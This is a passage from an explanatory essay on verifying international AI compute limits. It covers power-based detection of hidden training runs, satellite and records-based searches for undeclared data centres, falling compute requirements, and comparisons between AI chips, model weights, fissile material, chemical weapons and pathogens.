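If a tenth of the records are false, checking 29 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one, but if only one in a thousand is false, it takes 3,200 checks to reach a similar chance of 96 per cent.

Inspectors can check a declared run by repeating part of it only if the repeated calculation gives almost the same answer. AI chips can produce slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to allow some margin, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues list detecting data and code designed to pass such partial checks as an open problem. Repeating a declared run also cannot show that the developer ran nothing else.

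Few companies would want to give their models to a rival government's inspectors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the data that passes through it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. A hash is a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the original data. The verifier can later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks the data without showing it to the verifier.

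The design builds on several earlier proposals, including the "digital perimeters" in a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which would also record fingerprints of a data centre's traffic. The data centre's operator can watch the hashes leave and confirm that no secrets leave with them, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would not prevent a secret training run inside the building, but it would make it hard to get the results out. Inspectors would still have to check that the building had no other outside connection.

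### Undeclared work on known chips

The owner of a registered chip could use it to train a secret model while claiming that it is answering customers' questions. Training leaves a trace in the chip's power use because it repeatedly updates the model's weights, and each update changes how much power the chip draws. Inference, which means running a finished model, does not update the weights.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for this trace in readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and built a program that recognised training with 98.2 per cent accuracy. They then devised 20 families of methods for disguising training and tested the program on each family after showing it only the others. Its accuracy on the hardest cases was 43 to 87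 per cent.

The program also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of innocent runs. If the errors were independent, a data centre with 10,000 chips and no training would produce about 300 false alarms at each check. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together. Forged readings are a more serious problem, because an operator who controls the software could send false readings unless the chips had tamper-proof reporting.

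*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tested an external probe clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From the probe's readings, a detector distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it. The study also tested four ways of disguising training, each on a detector that had been trained on only the other three disguises. The detector caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised the last figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

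These detectors learn what training looks like, so a new disguise may fool them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything different. On one H200, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

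At that false alarm rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The rate for a busy chip is also very uncertain, because the tested chip was busy for only half an hour of the 8.8 hours. Kimpson found that if an operator runs training while the verifier is recording the declared work, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with training they know about.

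A single power meter for a whole data centre would be much simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated one in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, and it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small experiments, training with this disguise took 93 to 267 per cent more compute, so an operator with a fixed number of chips would take about two to four times as long. Nobody has tested this in real data centres, but if it holds there, a meter would delay rule-breakers even when it failed to catch them.

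Power use is much less helpful for showing how much work a machine has done. The energy that each operation takes depends on how the operator runs it. An operator can therefore do the declared work cheaply and spend the energy saved on secret work. Leaving out overheads such as cooling, the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

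*h*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)/*s*

Here *h* is the share of capacity the declared work uses, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the lowest and highest energy each declared operation might take, and *s* is the lowest energy for each hidden operation. If *h* is 0.5, *r*₁ is 1, *r*₂ is 1.6 and *s* is 0.8, hidden work could use up to 38 per cent of capacity. If inspectors repeat the declared work and find that *r*₂ is only 1.05, the limit falls to 3 per cent.

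*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to estimate how much hidden work could go undetected. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. With the strictest additional checks, including repeating the declared work, the amount that could not be ruled out fell to about 6 per cent.

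The power studies cover single chips, small groups of chips and simulations, and mostly test disguises that the researchers chose themselves. A government would have more money and could adapt its methods to the detector. Proponents reply that the government would also have to defeat several kinds of check at once, and that disguising power use would not stop a whistleblower from reporting the computing.

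### The search for hidden data centres

All these checks assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well investigators could find an undeclared data centre. They concluded that this search is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute that matters shrinks.

Large data centres are easy to spot because they need so much cooling. The table shows what investigators would look for at each size and how many operations the chips could complete in a year if each ran at 40 per cent of an H100's top speed, which is about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

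| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible | Operations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |

Satellites can search for data centres without the permission of the country being searched. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Aircraft can capture more detail, but a government can refuse them entry to its airspace.

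Electricity records can reveal a building that uses the same large amount of power day and night, though the verifier would need help from the local power company. In 2023 the world had an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check one by one. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of ordinary businesses also use about that much power.

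Sales records, building permits and informants can fill some of the gaps. Using public sources, Epoch AI located data centres that held 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips, although it searched only for very large sites. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer records.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. If a government was hiding them, sites with 10,000 to 100,000 could escape notice, though those near 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure is based on a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

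Whether this is good enough depends on the limit an agreement sets. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that name a strict limit on training compute. Two would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and one would ban those above 10²⁵. The strictest, which Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, would ban those above 10²⁴. At the speeds in the table, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed 10²⁷ operations, but a container with 100 chips could exceed 10²⁴ in about ten months. The strictest proposal would require monitoring of chips in quantities of about 16 H100s or more, which would be very hard to enforce on chips the verifier did not already know about.

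Koopmanschap and Barten do not address Iklé's question of what happens after a hidden site is found, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

### Falling compute requirements

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose an agreement sets its limit at the amount needed today for some dangerous capability, and that this amount falls threefold every year. An actor with one hundredth of the limit can reach the capability after *t* years, where

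3ᵗ = 100, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2

Assuming the compute required falls threefold a year, a capability that takes a site with 100,000 chips today would take one with 1,000 chips after 4.2 years. Investigators would then be looking for a building that could be mistaken for a hospital from above. The wait would be 6.6 years if the requirement fell twofold a year, and two years if it fell tenfold. At the threefold rate, an actor that also doubled its own compute every year would wait only 2.6 years.

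Governments could lower the limit each year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten note that tracking new chips and monitoring known ones do not depend on a site's size in the same way. If inspectors followed every new chip into a monitored data centre, the hidden stock could not grow and would shrink as old chips failed. Koopmanschap and Barten also suggest studying whether limits on research could slow the fall in compute requirements, although research is much harder to monitor than chips.

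Even a temporary limit might be useful if governments used the four years to prepare defences against a capability before small groups could develop it. But companies permitted to exceed the limit could produce the capability much sooner, and their models might leak.

Decentralised training is another difficulty, because developers can spread a training run across many sites connected by ordinary internet links, so no single building has to be large. Proponents reply that someone still has to get the chips, and that each extra site adds another chance of discovery. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of being found, an operation with 20 sites would have a 64 per cent chance of losing at least one. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that cloud companies could also detect customers who split a training run across several companies, provided that each company could recognise training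 on its own chips.

These checks offer the least protection once someone has a finished model, because running it takes far less compute than training it. Anyone with an open-weight model, or the stolen weights of a secret one, can run it on too few chips for any inspector to find, and one copy may be enough for some kinds of attack. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to the use of thousands of chips over several months, which covers training leading models and running them on a large scale.

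## How far comparisons between technologies hold

Supporters of AI controls often compare advanced chips with enriched uranium, while opponents tend to compare AI with electricity. An analogy is evidence only if the feature that produced the result in the old case is also present in the new one. Inspectors can audit uranium because it is a physical material they can weigh, so its history is evidence about other things they can count, but not about a computer file that anyone can copy.

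AI lacks some of the features that helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that only nine states have nuclear weapons because most governments weighed the advantages and drawbacks and decided against them. Governments and companies are competing to get advanced AI, so many more actors would want to break rules against it. Governments also created the nuclear industry. Acton describes nuclear technology as a military technology that also has peaceful uses, and even a privately run nuclear plant needs a government licence. Private companies developed today's leading AI models, mostly to sell them, so governments would be restricting something already in wide use.

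### Why some weapons are easier to limit

Coe and Vaynman judged the severity of the trade-off between transparency and security from the same negotiations they wanted to explain. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, try to infer its severity from two features of the technology itself.

One factor is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly the state could convert civilian equipment into weapons. If the two uses look alike, inspectors need to examine them more closely.

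The other feature is integration, meaning how deeply the technology is woven into the armed forces and the economy. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. Inspecting a highly integrated technology is risky, because an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many others. Together, the two features give four predictions:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreement possible with little or no inspection (warships, aircraft) |
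| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone" where agreements fail (cyber weapons, drones) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested these predictions on 24 weapon technologies. Some changed category over time, which gave 29 cases.

Long-range missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets around 1970. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites for the success of SALT I after the failed missile freeze of 1964. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites by 1962. The obstacle was telling Soviet missiles from space rockets, since both used the same boosters and launch facilities. By the early 1970s, American analysts could easily tell them apart because the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from pads above ground. Satellites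 improved over the same years, so both explanations may be partly right.

Anti-satellite weapons offer a more telling comparison, because poor relations between the superpowers cannot easily explain why they agreed on missiles in 1979 but not on these weapons. They signed SALT II in June that year, but made little progress on banning anti-satellite weapons in talks in 1978 and 1979. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American satellites, which by then served many military and commercial purposes.

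The theory has been easier to confirm than to refute, partly because Vaynman and Volpe classified both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. One of their five dead-zone cases, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count it as support for the theory because nobody can verify compliance. The convention is indeed unverifiable, but this means that even a signed treaty can count as the predicted failure. The theory also concerns whether rivals can agree on limits, not whether a rule-breaker can get around an export control. Its data cover only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, so they exclude components such as AI chips.

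On their account, states accepted nuclear inspections because an inspector at a power station learns little about the rest of a country's armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any wider military risk. Iran's case differs because information about its nuclear sites could by itself help an attacker.

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes a sharp distinction between civil and military nuclear programmes, but none between civil and military AI. This seems to contradict Vaynman and Volpe, who class civil and military uses of nuclear technology as hard to tell apart. The same enrichment plant can indeed make reactor fuel or bomb material, but the nuclear industry is fairly separate from the rest of the economy, and AI is not.

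In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. Inspectors would probably need to see a leading model's algorithms and training data to check what it is for, and no government or company wants to reveal those. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an "IAEA for AI" and propose a cartel of leading states and companies. Its members would require military AI systems to carry features that civilian ones lack, such as digital watermarks or special hardware. Companies might join to keep their government customers. American chemical firms had a similar reason to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention, since exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

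The obvious objection is that a government willing to break the rules can leave the watermark out of a military system it wants to hide. The chapter suggests audits and proposes withholding military AI from countries that do not comply. That would give the cartel leverage over its customers, but much less over its own leading members.

Checking chips may also reveal less than checking models. A power meter can show that a data centre is training a model without exposing the algorithm. If such devices work against a determined government, limits on large training runs might fall outside the dead zone even if limits on military AI in general do not.

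### Five technologies compared

The table compares five technologies on features that affect whether controls can work. The breakout times come from very different kinds of evidence, so only large differences between them mean much.

| | Fissile material | Chemical weapons | Pathogens | AI chips | AI model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chokepoints** | Enrichment and reprocessing plants | Some ingredients of nerve agents; none for chlorine | Few; suppliers of made-to-order DNA for some agents | One main chipmaker, one maker of its key machines, three makers of fast memory | The developer's security; none after public release |
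| **Detectability** | Good for large plants, poor for small ones | Fair: agents leave traces, but ordinary plants can hide production | Poor: small sites and the same equipment as vaccine work | Good for large data centres, poor below about 10,000 chips | Very poor |
| **Civilian use** | Narrow, mainly electricity | Very wide for many ingredients, slight for nerve agents | Very wide for the underlying biotechnology | Wide | Wide |
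| **Ease of copying** | None: more material takes more production | None: more agent takes more production | High: living agents multiply | None: every chip comes from a factory | Complete: copies are exact and almost free |
| **Breakout time** | Days or weeks with bomb-grade material and all else ready; often over a decade from nothing | Probably short for a state with a chemical industry | Four years for one improved Soviet anthrax weapon; perhaps less today | With 10,000 H100s, about 3 days for 10²⁴ operations and 8 years for 10²⁷ | Hours, for someone with the file and enough chips |
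| **Harm from one violation** | Very high if it produces a bomb | Usually local | Local for anthrax, possibly worldwide for a contagious agent | Low for one shipment | Depends on the model; public release gives it to everyone |

Inspectors can keep track of a technology by inventory only if it is hard to copy. Missing uranium shows up as a shortfall in the records, and so do missing chips, which is largely why Megaspeed came under suspicion. Someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. Investigators can still find signs of a break-in, but they cannot recover every copy.

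Chips and uranium differ in how long a leak matters. Uranium-235 hardly decays in a human lifetime, so 25 kilograms hidden today will still be enough for a bomb in fifty years. A hidden chip will eventually fail, and newer chips will outperform it long before then. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mostly on physics, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. An old chip therefore becomes more useful for reaching any given dangerous capability, even as it becomes less useful for matching the leading companies.

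Chips look even more like fissile material in the table's row on chokepoints. Kemp thinks many developing countries could build centrifuges, whereas only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them. By this measure, chips are currently easier to control than enriched uranium, but that advantage may not last. AI developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms, while bomb-makers have no practical substitute for uranium or plutonium.

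An AI model's weights have a chokepoint only while the developer keeps them private. Controlling access then means protecting a few companies from hackers and disloyal employees. Once a developer publishes the weights, there is no supplier left to control.

### Four positions on AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes applying two Cold War methods to AI: deterrence between superpowers, and non-proliferation against terrorists and other rogue actors. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI company Scale AI.

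The threat of sabotage would deter governments from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all intellectual work. Rivals could spy on such a project, corrupt its training or attack its cooling and power supply. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centre. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argues that it is already the default, because large data centres are hard to defend.

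Terrorists are less predictable than states, so Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict what they can obtain. Governments would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium and agree to ban the public release of models as capable as an expert virologist. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that any company can keep its model weights from a superpower without severely hindering its own work. They want security strong enough to stop terrorists, and they think public release could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival state.

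Neither part of this plan needs the rule-breaker's consent, but sabotage shares the weaknesses of bombing nuclear sites. Israel's attack on Osirak made Saddam want a bomb more, and inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium after the strikes of 2025. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND collection, writes that the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Governments might therefore sabotage ordinary AI projects too. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that rivals can agree in advance on which projects are acceptable, and that the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to admit inspectors.

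The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would halt the race instead. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but only small groups of chips could stay outside monitored facilities.

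The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limits on compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven. They think inspectors could enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That number could be hard to keep low if AI systems can do more of the research.

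Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and because, without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The MIRI draft partly answers these objections by including inspections and allowing members to disrupt a violator's project if sanctions fail. The draft acknowledges that the political will does not exist yet, but predicts that it will appear if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Both plans ultimately rely on force against a government that will not stop. They differ on whether governments will fear the technology itself or only a rival's possession of it.

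Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the draft treaty leaves existing chips in place, so a government that withdrew could quickly start a large training run. Dismantling the chips and their factories might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but it would also end many safe uses of AI. They rely instead on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison behind both plans. They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. They cite the smuggling of Nvidia chips and expect that Chinese companies will eventually match today's suppliers. They would rather build on bodies that manage widely available technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization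 and the US Food and Drug Administration.

Khan's network smuggled centrifuges for years, so smuggling alone does not distinguish chips from nuclear technology. The prospect of Chinese chip production is a stronger reason to distinguish them, because a supplier's refusal to sell has little effect once the buyer can make the same product. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can still gain time, and say the important question is how governments use it.

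Their third argument is that even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. They offer this as a reason to drop the nuclear model, but it also supports partial controls. If they are right, halving a rival's supply of chips can be useful even when the rival gets the rest. The argument is weaker for a specific danger, such as a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, because a small improvement may be enough to make a harmless model dangerous.

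The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without acting as a separate species. They argue that non-proliferation is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, and that it can leave everyone dependent on a few models, so that one flaw affects many users at once.

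Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be cheap to carry out and too difficult to defend against. Even where defenders can eventually succeed, as they might with computer networks, attackers may get capable AI before the defences are ready. Supporters of resilience can answer that a society will need these defences if restrictions eventually fail. Planning for that failure seems reasonable, since the best open-weight model is only months behind the leading public ones.

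Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but expect people and organisations to change more slowly than the technology. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that go beyond non-proliferation and making the models safe. This is compatible with some restrictions, as they favour a "broad portfolio" of defences and agree that slowing change can provide valuable time. They disagree with MIRI mainly about whether defences can ever be good enough against the most capable systems.

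### When one violation is enough

One violation defeats a regime if it causes most of the harm that the regime was meant to prevent. Vaynman and Volpe's chapter suggests that this is likely when cheating brings a large advantage that the cheater can keep secret for a long time or use quickly. Agreements then become too dangerous to sign. Some people go further and reject any control that a single cheater could evade.

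Chemical weapons do not usually meet this test. Syria cheated and killed people with the sarin it kept, but it could have killed many more with the stockpile it gave up. Nuclear weapons come closer, since one bomb could destroy much of a city. But North Korea's first bomb did not give it the power of a large arsenal, and no other NPT member is known to have built a bomb since. Once a country has a bomb, the attempt to keep it non-nuclear has failed, but limits on its arsenal can still reduce the damage in a war.

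A single shipment of smuggled chips does even less to defeat chip controls, because developers need thousands of chips to train a leading model. A regime that stops four-fifths of the supply leaves a rival with far less capacity, even though many smugglers succeed.

The claim is most plausible for a contagious pathogen that spreads around the world, because one release could be a catastrophe. But limiting the number of people who have the pathogen still makes a release less likely. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of releasing it in a year, the chance of at least one release within *t* years is

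1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

Suppose *p* is 1 per cent. With 100 holders, the chance of a release within a year is 63 per cent. With 10 holders, it is about 10 per cent and takes ten years to reach 63 per cent. Restriction greatly reduces the risk in any one year, but over a long enough period it only postpones the catastrophe, unless governments use the time to develop vaccines, find outbreaks earlier or remove the remaining stocks.

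Superintelligence would also meet the test if Scher and colleagues are right that anyone who builds it, anywhere, threatens everyone. The violation that matters would then be completing the system. A hidden project might need many chips for months or years, and each month gives others another chance to find it. Limits on chips and research could therefore help even though a single success would be disastrous. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty might not last, and that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the halt.

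The effect of stealing model weights depends on what the thief does with them. If a government steals a model and keeps it secret, only one more party has it. Once anyone publishes the weights, nobody can undo it or keep that model from criminals. The developer can still protect its next model, so outsiders may remain some months behind. The value of that delay depends on the threat. Three months might be enough to find and fix the worst flaws in widely used software, but probably not to develop a vaccine and distribute it around the world.
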